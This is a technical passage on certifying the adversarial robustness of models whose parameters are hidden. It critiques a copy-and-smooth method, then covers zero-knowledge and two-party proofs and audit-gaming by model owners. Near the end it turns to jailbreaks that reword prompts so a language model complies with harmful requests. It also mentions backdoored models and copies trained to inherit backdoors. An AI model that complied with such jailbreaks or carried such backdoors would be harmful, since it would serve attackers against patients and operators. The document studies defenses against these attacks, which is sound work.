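| Target model | Target | Copy trained on the target's own training images | Copy trained on similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.01% | 92.74% | 88.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.15% | 93.01% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.56% | 92.87% | 87.90% |

The middle copies are less relevant to the hospital, because Li and colleagues assume the owner withholds its training data. The last column uses CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of photographs that differs slightly from CIFAR-10. The copies in that column lose 4 to 6 points.

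In another test, they split the CIFAR-10 training set in half and trained the target on one half and the copy on the other. The ResNet-34 target reached 89.92% and its copy 89.67%. The hospital is in a similar position if its X-rays resemble the ones the company trained on.

The split test also suggests that the queries may be unnecessary. The target learned from correct labels on its half, so a defender with correct labels for the other, similar half could presumably train an equally accurate model without querying the target. Copying therefore mainly helps a defender who has images but no labels, which is not the hospital's situation.

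A model and its copy can be equally accurate and still give different answers. The ResNet-34 is wrong on 6.85% of images and its copy on 6.99%. If their errors have no image in common, the two models disagree on 13.84% of all images. Li and colleagues define the copying task as minimizing such disagreement but report only accuracies. The hospital would need to count disagreements, especially on X-rays that show a collapsed lung.

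### What the certificate covers

A certificate for the copy guarantees only the copy's answers. Suppose the smoothed copy labels an X-ray "healthy" with a certified radius of 0.5. An attacker may still be able to change the answer from the company's model with a much smaller alteration, because the proof uses only the copy's predictions on noisy versions of the X-ray.

The guarantee is useful if the hospital takes its diagnoses from the copy instead of the company's model, because the copy's mistakes then affect those diagnoses. Replacing the model can even remove some of the original's dangers. If a dishonest trainer had hidden a signature-based backdoor in the company's model, the hospital's queries would almost certainly never contain a valid signature, so the copy would have no chance to learn the backdoor.

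Li and colleagues also propose using the copy as a filter in front of the target. The defender certifies each incoming image with the copy and forwards it to the target only if certification succeeds. In their CIFAR-10 test, which used 1,000 noisy versions of each image, more than 90% of clean images passed the filter.

A filter that certifies images on a copy of the model gives no guarantee about the target's answers to the images that pass. The copy would process an X-ray with a valid backdoor signature as an ordinary X-ray, so the filter could certify it and send it on to the company's model, which would return the attacker's chosen answer. An ordinary adversarial example could also pass if only the target misclassified it. Filtering may still stop attacks that push an image close to the copy's decision boundary, but that would be an empirical defense.

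The hospital could close this gap by accepting an answer only when the company's label matches the copy's certified label. Every accepted answer would then have the copy's guarantee. The company's model could only block a diagnosis, though an attacker could still make it do so.

### Certified accuracy against white-box smoothing

Li and colleagues compared the smoothed copy with two white-box defenses on CIFAR-10: their own smoothing method applied directly to the original model, and standard randomized smoothing. They also tested ZO-AE-DS, the query-trained denoiser with an autoencoder. For ℓ2 they report these certified accuracies:

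| ℓ2 radius | Copy | Li and colleagues' smoothing on the original | Standard smoothing on the original | ZO-AE-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.00% | 77.52% | 75.41% | 12.92% |
| 0.5 | 64.28% | 64.94% | 65.20% | 12.65% |
| 1.0 | 49.15% | 49.39% | 45.40% | 11.68% |
| 2.0 | 33.20% | 34.10% | 33.52% | 11.09% |
| 3.0 | 26.71% | 26.07% | 26.17% | 10.55% |

On these figures, certifying the copy instead of the original lowers certified accuracy by less than two percentage points at any of these radii. The copy trained on CIFAR-10.1 does about as well at small radii but a few points worse at large ones.

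The table's figures for standard smoothing are far higher than those other researchers have measured. At radius 0.5, the table gives 65.20%, while Zhang and colleagues report 41.19% and Hong and colleagues 38.6%. At radius 2.0, it gives 33.52%, about ten times the 3.4% that Hong and colleagues report using the same number of test images and noisy copies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, advises researchers to explain any conflict with earlier results, but Li and colleagues do not explain this one.

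The results at radius 3.0 should not be possible. The strongest Gaussian noise used has σ = 1.0, so with 4,000 noisy copies and the usual 0.1% error probability, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 2.92.

Other figures are impossible or suspicious for simpler reasons. Li and colleagues certified 500 images, so each certified accuracy should be a multiple of 0.2%, but they report 64.28%, which would be 321.4 images. Averaging over several runs could produce such a number, but they don't describe any averaging. For ℓ1, their method's certified accuracy on the original model rises from 36.14% at radius 1.75 to 39.90% at 2.0. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, because every image certified beyond 2.0 is also certified beyond 1.75. The increase could be due to a typing error.

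If the same fault inflated every column, the copy and the original might still be about equally easy to certify. This is plausible because a copy with similar accuracy should also respond similarly to training on noise, but the table is weak evidence for it.

### The ℓ∞ results

Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64.54% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no classifier can achieve this.

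An attacker with that radius can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. If a classifier certifies a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, both with radii above 0.5, it must give each of them the same label as the grey picture. The cat and the truck therefore share a label, which is wrong for at least one of them. All correctly certified pictures must then belong to a single class, and since each class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, certified accuracy can be about 10% at most. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses the same grey picture to show that no defense can beat random guessing at this radius.

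A different colour scale would not make the results valid. If values ran from −1 to 1, a change of radius 1.0 could turn every picture grey, yet Li and colleagues report 49.20% at that radius. Some developers instead divide colour values by their standard deviation, which would raise the limit to about 2.5, but the paper still reports 26.42% at radius 3.0.

The units could be the problem, since Hong and colleagues multiply some of their ℓ∞ radii by 255, so that a radius of 1 means one colour level. Testing this requires converting the ℓ∞ radius to ℓ2. If an attacker changes all d colour values by r, the ℓ2 norm of the change is r√d. With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same conversion.

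| Meaning of the reported ℓ∞ radius "0.5" | Equivalent ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy expected from the ℓ2 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 27.7 | 0% |
| 0.5 colour levels, or 0.5/255 | 0.11 | at least 76% |
| An ℓ2 radius that nobody converted | 0.5 | 64.28% |

Only the last reading fits the reported 64.54%. It also fits the other radii, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results for the copy differ by less than 1.5 points at every radius. Li and colleagues give one formula for the certified radius in every norm, and it has the form of the standard ℓ2 formula. The most likely explanation is that they listed ℓ2 radii as ℓ∞ radii, but this is an inference. If so, the true ℓ∞ radii would be 55 times smaller, and a listed radius of 0.5 would correspond to about 2.3 colour levels.

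Another table in the preprint supports this. On SVHN, Gaussian noise scores 1.424 for ℓ2 and 0.071 for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the copy scores 1.162 for ℓ2 and 1.156 for ℓ∞. Both datasets have images of the same size, so the ℓ∞ score should be far below the ℓ2 score on both.

The units in *UniCR* are consistent. For the fifth of ImageNet images with the largest radii, *UniCR* reports an average radius of 2.43 for ℓ2 and 1.60/255 for ℓ∞ under standard smoothing. After rounding, the ℓ∞ value equals the ℓ2 value divided by √d, which is 388 for ImageNet. The paper's CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ cover radii from 2/255 to 10/255, which are realistic.

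Li and colleagues' own attacks also contradict large ℓ∞ certificates. The copy trained on CIFAR-10 images lowered the success rate of ℓ∞ attacks by only about 10 points, from nearly 100%. They conclude that randomized smoothing fails against ℓ∞ attacks in practice despite its proofs, but a valid certificate cannot fail against an attack within its radius, so either the attacks were larger than the true radii or the radii were wrong. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the usual size on CIFAR-10, can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, which is more than most smoothing certificates cover.

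A better noise distribution would not solve this. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved that when a method uses only the labels of noisy copies, the largest useful ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 1/√d is about two thirds of one colour level.

### How a search can overstate the radius

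DUCD's certificates have another weakness, which would remain with the right units. For most kinds of noise there is no simple formula for the certified radius, so Hong and colleagues search for it numerically. The theory defines a boundary around each image, and no change inside the boundary can alter the majority vote. The certified radius is the distance to the nearest point on it. Li and colleagues use the same search:

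1. Choose a direction in which to change the image.
2. Lengthen or shorten the change, by repeated halving, until it just reaches the boundary.
3. Measure the size of the change in the chosen norm.
4. Repeat for many directions, moving them toward the best one so far, and report the smallest size as the radius.

Step 4 uses particle swarm optimization, which often finds good solutions but does not guarantee the best one. If it misses the direction in which the boundary is nearest, the reported radius is too large. Yang and colleagues likewise note that checking one direction gives only an upper bound on the radius, unless symmetry shows that no other direction is worse.

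For example, suppose an image has two colour values and the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around it. Changing only one value reaches the boundary at (1, 0), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Changing both equally reaches it at (0.71, 0.71), so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.71. A search that changed only one value at a time would give a radius of 1, and its certificate would cover the change (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle.

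With 3,072 colour values, the same mistake makes the ℓ∞ radius 55 times too large and equal to the ℓ2 radius. A search that started from single-value changes and never moved far from them could therefore also have produced Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ results. Hong and colleagues avoid this by starting the ℓ∞ search with equal changes to all values.

Errors in CROWN go the other way and can only make the radius too small.

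Hong and colleagues checked their search against noise distributions with known formulas, found close agreement, and consider the remaining error negligible. Their calculation of statistical confidence assumes the search found the true minimum, but where no formula exists, they have nothing to check the result against. Even with Gaussian noise, some of their figures are slightly inconsistent. On handwritten digits, with 784 values per image, the ℓ2 score should be 28 times the ℓ∞ score, but their scores of 2.198 and 0.0879 have a ratio of 25, so at least one of them is off.

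Their best results are also open to doubt because they depend on tuning the noise separately for each image, which improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5 from 38.6% to 48.4%. An attacker's change to an image could lead the tuning to different noise, so Sun and colleagues certify their choice of noise level. DUCD avoids the problem by using one noise distribution for all images.

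### The comparison with ZO-AE-DS

Li and colleagues give ZO-AE-DS a certified accuracy of 12.92% at ℓ2 radius 0.25. Zhang and colleagues measured 54.87%.

The query budget probably explains most of the difference. Li and colleagues gave every black-box method 20 million queries. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one pass through the training images takes 9.65 million queries, so 20 million would cover about two of the 600 passes. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues do not say how long training ran.

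The results fit the explanation. The certified accuracy of ZO-AE-DS falls only from 12.92% at radius 0.25 to 10.55% at radius 3.0. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. A barely trained denoiser could easily make a classifier behave this way by turning all pictures into similar ones.

An equal budget is a fair test for a defender limited to 20 million queries, and such a defender should not choose ZO-AE-DS. The test provides little evidence about how the methods compare when both are fully trained. Li and colleagues did not include a ready-made diffusion denoiser, which needs no training queries and would have been a stronger competitor.

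### Copying the model an owner wants to keep secret

DUCD is meant for owners who will not share their models, but it is a form of model extraction because it gives the defender a working substitute. Nayak and colleagues are more open about this overlap in *Data-Free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, where they say that their defender uses a "model stealing strategy". They use the stolen copy to train a component that cleans images before passing them to the owner's model, which still gives the answers. DUCD's substitute gives the answers itself, so the hospital could cancel its subscription to the owner's model.

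The company would have good reason to stop the copying. DUCD's 20 million queries exceed the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, although one image query reveals much less than a long exchange with a language model. The usual countermeasures would affect an honest defender as much as someone stealing the model.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a countermeasure that would be worse for the hospital. The owner changes the model's answers so that any copy trained on them acquires a backdoor. A trigger larger than the certified radius could then control the hospital's diagnoses.

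A company that agrees to the copying could instead smooth its own model, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would work about as well. An authorized copy makes more sense when the company cannot smooth the model itself, for example because it is closing the service or has only an old sealed device.

### Membership inference

Li and colleagues base the claim of privacy mainly on a test of membership inference, in which an attacker guesses which images were in the target's training set. The attacker guessed correctly about 57% of the time when querying the target and about 52% when querying the copy, where random guessing would give 50%. When they trained and certified the copy on different images from the target's, the rate for the copy fell below 51%.

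This drop could matter to patients if the hospital offered the copy to others. But it does not protect them from anyone who can still query the company's model, including the hospital, which must query it millions of times to make the copy. The test also concerns only the privacy of training data, not the owner's interest in keeping the model's abilities to itself.

An average success rate can hide serious leaks. An attacker who identified 40 of 1,000 patients with certainty and guessed the rest would also be right 52% of the time. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used stronger attacks on distilled models to show that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. Their attacks work best when the copy's training data resembles the original's. In DUCD's main experiment, the two sets are identical. A hospital whose X-rays closely resembled the company's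 would get the most accurate copy, but the company's training data would have the weakest privacy.

The hospital's own patients also face a new risk, because the copy could leak information about the hospital X-rays used to train it. Jagielski and colleagues studied this kind of leakage as well. The hospital would have to test the copy for these leaks too before sharing it with partner clinics.

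## Proving robustness while the parameters stay hidden

With the company's help, the hospital can get a certificate for the company's own model rather than for a copy of it. The company has the parameters, so it can run CROWN on any X-ray, but the hospital can't see the computation. Two cryptographic systems from 2026 let the hospital take part without seeing the parameters. PANDA lets the company prove that it computed valid bounds. SecureCROWN lets the two compute the bounds together while each keeps its own data secret.

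### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a secret number without revealing it. One common kind, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public elements g and h of a mathematical group in which raising a number to a power is easy but undoing it is infeasible. To commit to a weight m, the company picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ · hʳ

The random r hides the weight m, because every possible weight gives C for some value of r. The company also can't switch to another weight later, because it can't feasibly find a different weight and a value of r that give the same C.

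A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple case, the company proves that it knows the number inside C:

1. The company picks random numbers k and s and sends T = gᵏ · hˢ.
2. The hospital replies with a random number e.
3. The company returns a = k + e·m and b = s + e·r.
4. The hospital checks that gᵃ · hᵇ = T · Cᵉ.

The random k masks m in the third step, so the hospital learns nothing about the weight. A company that did not know m could prepare a correct reply for one value of e, but it must send T before it sees e. In practice, the company usually computes e from its own earlier messages with a hash function whose output it can't control. The exchange then becomes a file anyone can check.

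### How PANDA proves a bound

Zhong and colleagues presented PANDA in August 2026. It extends such proofs from single numbers to all the steps of CROWN. For one X-ray, it works as follows:

1. The company and the hospital agree on the X-ray, an ℓ∞ radius, the network's architecture and the claim, for example that the margin for "healthy" stays positive.
2. The company runs CROWN privately and keeps every intermediate value.
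3. The company commits to the weights and to all these values.
4. For each step of CROWN, the company proves that the committed values satisfy the step's equations and inequalities.
5. The hospital checks the proofs against the commitments.

For the small network with two hidden units, the hospital would learn that the margin stays positive without learning the bound of 0.625 or the coefficients used to compute it.

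CROWN has to find a line above and a line below each activation function, the function that a unit applies to its weighted sum. Proving every operation of a program is slow, so in PANDA the company finds these lines outside the proof and proves only that they are valid. In the small network, CROWN used the upper line 0.917·z + 0.092 for inputs from −0.1 to 1.1. This line meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the range, at (−0.1, 0) and (1.1, 1.1). The graph bends upward, so a line through two of its points lies on or above it everywhere in between, and checking the two ends is enough to prove that the line is valid for the whole range.

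Smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh need four checks. The gap between a line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points. One of these points, z₂, may lie beyond the upper end u of the range, where the line doesn't have to stay above the curve. Telling the hospital whether it does would reveal something about the weights. The company instead proves one inequality that covers both cases:

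(u − z₂) · (line(z₂) − curve(z₂)) ≥ 0

If z₂ is below u, the first factor is positive, so the line can't be below the curve at z₂. If z₂ is above u, both factors can be negative, and the hospital can't tell which case occurred.

Most of CROWN's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes fewer operations than calculating it. To test whether A = B·C, a checker can pick a random vector v and compare A·v with B·(C·v). For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product almost always fails the test. PANDA uses a related random check on the committed matrices.

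The proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA scales and rounds every value. At a scale of 1,000, 0.917 becomes 917 and 1.1 becomes 1,100. Their product, 1,008,700, has a scale of a million. The company divides it by 1,000 to return to the original scale, which gives 1,008 with a remainder of 700. It then proves that 1,008,700 = 1,000 · 1,008 + 700 and that the remainder is between 0 and 999. It proves the range by showing that the remainder appears in a public table of allowed values. Such lookups took 62% of the proving time for a ReLU network with three layers and 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

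### PANDA's speed and limits

Zhong and colleagues tested up to 100 inputs per network and attempted proofs only for those that ordinary CROWN had certified. PANDA produced proofs for all of them. In the table, 4 × 1,024 means four layers with 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

| Task and network | Inputs certified | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 × 20, ReLU | 97 | 23 seconds | 1.0 second | 3 MB |
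| Handwritten digits, 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 100 | 226 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 × 1,024, tanh | 99 | 334 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 32 MB |
| Medical queries of high or low risk, 2 × 128, ReLU | 54 | 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |
| Text by a human or a robot, 2 × 128, ReLU | 3 | 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |
| Safe actions for a lunar lander, 3 × 64, ReLU | 18 | 37 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 5 MB |

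For the largest networks, which have 2.9 million parameters, Zhong and colleagues summarize the times as 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to verify on one processor core. CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds on the largest ReLU network, so proving takes the company about 500 times as long. The hospital's check takes about 20 times as long as running CROWN would if the hospital had the parameters. For a network of this size, proving results for 200 X-rays a day would occupy one of the company's processor cores for about 12.6 hours.

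FairProof, an earlier system from 2024, could handle only tiny networks because it enumerates combinations of active and inactive units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. On the smallest digit network, with 20 units per hidden layer, it ran for more than an hour without finishing on four of five images and ran out of memory on the fifth. On networks it can handle, its proofs are much smaller and faster to check, at 19 KB and 0.02 seconds.

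PANDA's timings come from a prototype without zero-knowledge protection, so its proofs could reveal something about the weights. Zhong and colleagues warn against using the prototype for confidential models. They estimate that adding the protection would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

Rounding is a more serious problem. On average, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by 0.01% for the largest ReLU network but by 6.33% for the tanh network of the same size. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding can never cause a fragile input to be certified. A valid PANDA proof therefore shows that the rounded calculation passes all its checks, but does not quite guarantee that the input is robust. Zhong and colleagues report that another 2026 system, Azkaban, has a proof that rounding cannot cause false certificates, but takes longer to prove each result and produces much larger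 proofs.

An X-ray classifier would probably be larger than any network in these tests. For 224-by-224-pixel colour images, a first layer of 1,024 fully connected units would alone have 154 million weights, more than 50 times as many as PANDA's largest network. Image classifiers usually need fewer weights because they apply the same small filter across the picture, but Zhong and colleagues did not test such networks. In theory, doubling the number of units in every layer multiplies PANDA's computation by about eight.

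The company also has to disclose its architecture. It could disguise the exact layer sizes by adding dummy layers and weights, but this would make the proof slower.

### Secure two-party computation

PANDA requires the hospital to show the company its X-ray and the radius it wants, so a hospital that isn't allowed to upload patients' images can't use it. Secure two-party computation lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Song and colleagues used it in July 2026 to build SecureCROWN, which hides the X-ray from the company and the weights from the hospital.

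Each party splits its numbers into two random-looking shares. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around after 99, like a two-digit counter. The company can split a weight of 37 into 62 and 75, because their sum, 137, wraps around to 37. It keeps 62 and sends 75 to the hospital. The hospital learns nothing about the weight from 75, since every possible weight is the sum of 75 and some other share. The hospital splits the pixel values of its X-ray in the same way. SecureCROWN's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴.

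To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication needs help from a third party, the dealer, who hands out shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c beforehand. To multiply x by y, the parties reveal only the differences e = x − a and d = y − b. They then compute shares of

x·y = c + d·a + e·b + d·e

For example, with x = 3, y = 5, a = 7 and b = 2, the values are c = 14, e = −4 and d = 3, and the formula gives 14 + 21 − 8 − 12 = 15. The differences do not reveal x and y because a and b are random and secret.

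CROWN also has to treat a ReLU differently depending on whether its input is always positive, always negative or undecided, and neither party may learn which case applies. Song and colleagues therefore use one formula for all three. For an input between l and u, the slope of the upper line is

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001)

In the small network, z₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so its slope is 1.1/1.2001, or 0.917 as before. The slope is almost exactly 1 for z₁, which is always positive, and 0 for a unit whose input is always negative. Adding 0.0001 to the denominator prevents division by zero.

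At the end, the company sends the hospital its share of the lower bound on the margin, and the hospital adds its own. The company learns nothing about the X-ray, the radius or the label. The hospital learns the bound, which is more information than PANDA's yes or no. In the small network, the bound at the input (1, 0.5) is 1.25 for radius 0 and 1.05 for radius 0.1. The hospital could calculate from these two numbers that the absolute values of the gradient's components add up to 2. A dishonest customer could collect many such bounds to help copy the model. The company would see how many queries the customer sent but not their content.

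### SecureCROWN's certificates and their radii

Song and colleagues tested SecureCROWN on fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They drew 100 images for each network and excluded those it misclassified, so each count below is also a percentage of all 100 drawn.

| Network | Radius (ℓ∞) | Radius in colour levels | Images certified out of 100 | Data exchanged per run |
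|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 × 20 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 99 | 0.8 MB |
| Digits, 2 × 20 | 0.045 | 11.5 | 43 | 0.8 MB |
| Digits, 5 × 256 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 50 | 113 MB |
| Digits, 7 × 256 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 30 | 239 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 100 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 24 | 86 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 100 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 32 | 144 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 × 200 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 28 | 604 MB |

SecureCROWN reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN on every image. A run took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The largest network, with about 940,000 parameters, took at least 151 seconds. For that network, the dealer also had to prepare 31 GB of random data, and every run needs fresh data.

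The CIFAR-10 certificates have no practical value because their radii are about half a colour level or less, and image files store only whole levels. At a radius of two levels, SecureCROWN certified none of the 45 images that the 5 × 100 network classified correctly. Ordinary CROWN gives the same results on these networks, so the cryptography is not the cause.

Each run also bounds only one margin, but a complete certificate for a ten-class model requires bounds on nine. The counts in the table seem to be based on one margin per image. If so, fewer images would have complete certificates than the table shows.

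Zhong and colleagues do not state PANDA's radii, but the digit results also suggest roughly what they were. Both groups used small digit networks from the study that introduced CROWN. On the 2 × 20 design, SecureCROWN certified 99 images at radius 0.015 and 43 at 0.045, while PANDA certified 97. If the networks were the same, PANDA's radius was probably much closer to 0.015. The radius was probably smaller still for PANDA's largest networks, since SecureCROWN certified only half the images at 0.015 on the much smaller 5 × 256 network.

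SecureCROWN's guarantees assume that both parties follow the protocol. A dishonest company could add 5 to its share of the final result, and the hospital would see a bound that was 5 too high. The guarantees also assume that the dealer doesn't collude with either party. If the dealer told the company the value of a, the company could add a to the revealed difference x − a and recover the pixel value x.

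To estimate how much time and communication protection against cheating would add, Song and colleagues ran the same algorithm in MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose toolkit for secure computation. On the 5 × 256 digit network, MP-SPDZ with protection took 586 seconds and exchanged 10.88 terabytes. Without protection, MP-SPDZ took 183 seconds and exchanged 1.26 terabytes, while SecureCROWN took 4.3 seconds and exchanged 113 MB. They expect a specialized version with protection to be much faster than the toolkit, but have not built one.

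SecureCROWN has its own soundness gap because the 0.0001 in the slope formula slightly shifts CROWN's lines, so a bound very close to zero could have the wrong sign. Song and colleagues saw no verdicts change even when they made the constant a thousand times larger.

### Choosing the model after seeing the test

Even a correct proof can mislead if the company chooses its model with the test in mind. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, demonstrated this for cryptographic audits of accuracy, fairness and the privacy of training data. In their main example, an insurance company wants to deny claims but has to prove that its model is accurate on an auditor's dataset. If the company knows the dataset in advance, it can proceed as follows:

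1. It puts the auditor's records into the training data with their correct labels.
2. For each record, it adds slightly altered versions with the label "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree honestly on this data.

The tree is right on every audit record and denies nearly all others. A proof of correct training would not expose this, because the company manipulated the data and then trained correctly. In experiments on public datasets, models produced by such attacks had over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on new records from the same source. The company could also pass a standard statistical test that compares the training data with the audit data by adding more copies of the audit records to the training data.

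Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. They propose changing the order of events so that the company commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh data, and the company proves its result only after that.

They did not examine PANDA or SecureCROWN, but the order of events matters for robustness too. A model that answers "healthy" for every image is perfectly robust. If the company saw an X-ray before committing, it could commit to such a model and give a valid proof with any radius. In Zhong and colleagues' description of PANDA, the parties agree on the image before the company commits. However, the formal version includes a fixed commitment to the model, which the company could publish in advance. The hospital should insist that the company do so and use the same commitment for every X-ray.

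SecureCROWN has no commitment to the model, so the company could enter different weights each time. The company never sees the X-ray and so can't tailor the weights to it, but it could always enter a more robust and less accurate model than the one it sells. MP-SPDZ's protection wouldn't prevent this, because it ensures a correct calculation with whatever weights the company enters.

A company that advertised its certified accuracy on a public test set could use the insurer's trick and train a model to be right and stable only around the public images. Every certificate would be true, but the score would mean little for the hospital's X-rays. The hospital would need a score on fresh X-rays with known diagnoses, and it would have to keep those X-rays secret until the company had committed.

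Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 fresh records are enough to measure accuracy to within two percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. The same formula applies to certified accuracy. For PANDA's largest ReLU network, 10,000 proofs would take 26 days on one processor core and fill 170 GB. Proofs for 500 X-rays would take about 31 hours and give a margin of error of six percentage points at 95% confidence.

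### Checking which model the company serves

A proof about committed weights does not show that the company's servers use those weights. Luck and colleagues describe a standard solution, in which the company publishes its commitment and then attaches to every answer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it.

The hospital would not need this extra proof for an X-ray that has a PANDA proof. The PANDA proof covers the X-ray itself as well as the images around it, so it already establishes the committed model's answer. The hospital could use that answer and ignore any other from the company's server. It would still need the extra proof for X-rays that CROWN fails to certify and for any it doesn't submit to PANDA.

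A positive bound from SecureCROWN certifies the model's answer only for the weights the company entered. SecureCROWN does not check that these match the weights on the company's server or those used in the previous run.

### Relying on the company, a chip or an evaluator

If the hospital trusts the company to enter the right weights and follow SecureCROWN's protocol, it could also trust the company to run CROWN and report the result. The cryptography then keeps the X-ray private but adds no evidence of robustness, so a hospital that already uploads its X-rays gains little from it.

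Certification run by the model's owner takes much less computation than either cryptographic system. The company could also use α,β-CROWN, a stronger verifier that splits the problem into cases, which neither PANDA nor SecureCROWN does. The hospital could test a reported radius by sending X-rays with alterations that stay within it. If the model's answer changed on even one, the certificate would be false.

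Secure hardware removes some of the need for trust. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement identifying the program. The company could load its weights into such a processor together with a verifier whose code the hospital has checked. The program would return the certified radius and a fingerprint of the weights. If the same sealed program also answered the hospital's ordinary queries, the hospital would know that the certified model was the one in use.

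This would be far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the verifier directly. However, the hospital has to trust the manufacturer and the seal. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing key from Intel's SGX, an early version of this technology. A company with such a key could forge the signed statements, and it would have plenty of opportunity to extract one because the processor would be in its own building.

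Alternatively, the company could let an outside evaluator work with the parameters on its premises. The evaluator could run any verifier, check whether the tested weights match those on the servers and publish the results. Two AI developers made broadly similar arrangements in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

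Neither company set up its arrangement to issue robustness certificates, and both decided who could come in and what they could examine. A hospital relying on such an arrangement would depend on the company's choice of evaluator and terms of access, and would need a new visit after every model update.

### Cooperation and retraining

All of these methods need the owner's cooperation, whether to run the proofs, join the computation, load the weights into the processor or give the evaluator access. Randomized smoothing through queries does not, though. A company might refuse to cooperate because of the cost or because it expects a bad result. It might also agree, since a proof could satisfy customers who would otherwise demand to see the parameters.

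PANDA, SecureCROWN and the other methods certify the model as it is, so a classifier that wasn't trained for robustness will probably get a poor result. Adding a denoiser and a majority vote, however, gives the hospital a more robust classifier than it started with.

The company could retrain its classifier for robustness before committing to it, and this need not slow the proofs. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of PANDA, each proof for the largest ReLU design took 172 seconds after adversarial training and 226 seconds without it.

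If the company refuses to retrain but agrees to prove its answers, the hospital could combine the two approaches. Proofs tied to one commitment would show that the model stayed the same during the vote, as smoothing requires. The company would have to supply a proof for each noisy copy, or at least 1,000 proofs per X-ray.

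## Certificates for closed language models

Suppose the hospital adds an assistant for patients to its website, built on another company's language model. The hospital can send text to the model and read the replies, but it cannot access the parameters. It wants the assistant to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to forge a prescription. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways to extend or reword them so that the model complies. This kind of attack is called a jailbreak. The attacker is now the user, who writes the whole prompt.

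### From "same answer" to "still refuses"

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The hospital can't add a little Gaussian noise to a word, because nothing lies halfway between "aspirin" and "morphine". It has to mask, delete or replace whole tokens or characters, so the size of a change is the number of tokens or characters that differ. This number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewording may preserve its meaning.

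The attacker also has little reason to keep the change small. Someone who tampers with an X-ray has to get it past a radiologist, but usually nobody inspects a chatbot user's prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the text an attacker adds can be longer than the harmful request.

The replies cause another problem. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can word a refusal in countless ways. Researchers therefore use a judge, a program that reads each reply and decides whether the model refused or complied. The judge may look for typical phrases or be a second language model. A certificate for a prompt x then has this form:

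For every prompt x′ that differs from x by at most d tokens, the system refuses x′ with probability at least τ.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three properties that a defender could certify in place of "refuses": a detector still flags the prompt as harmful, the reply does not begin with "sure", or a judge finds the whole reply safe. Blocking "sure" helps only against attacks that try to produce that word. The hospital wants the third property, but Chen and colleagues expect practical certificates for it to remain difficult and certify detectors instead.

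A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect certificate, so results on ordinary questions matter as much for language models as clean accuracy does for image classifiers.

### SmoothLLM

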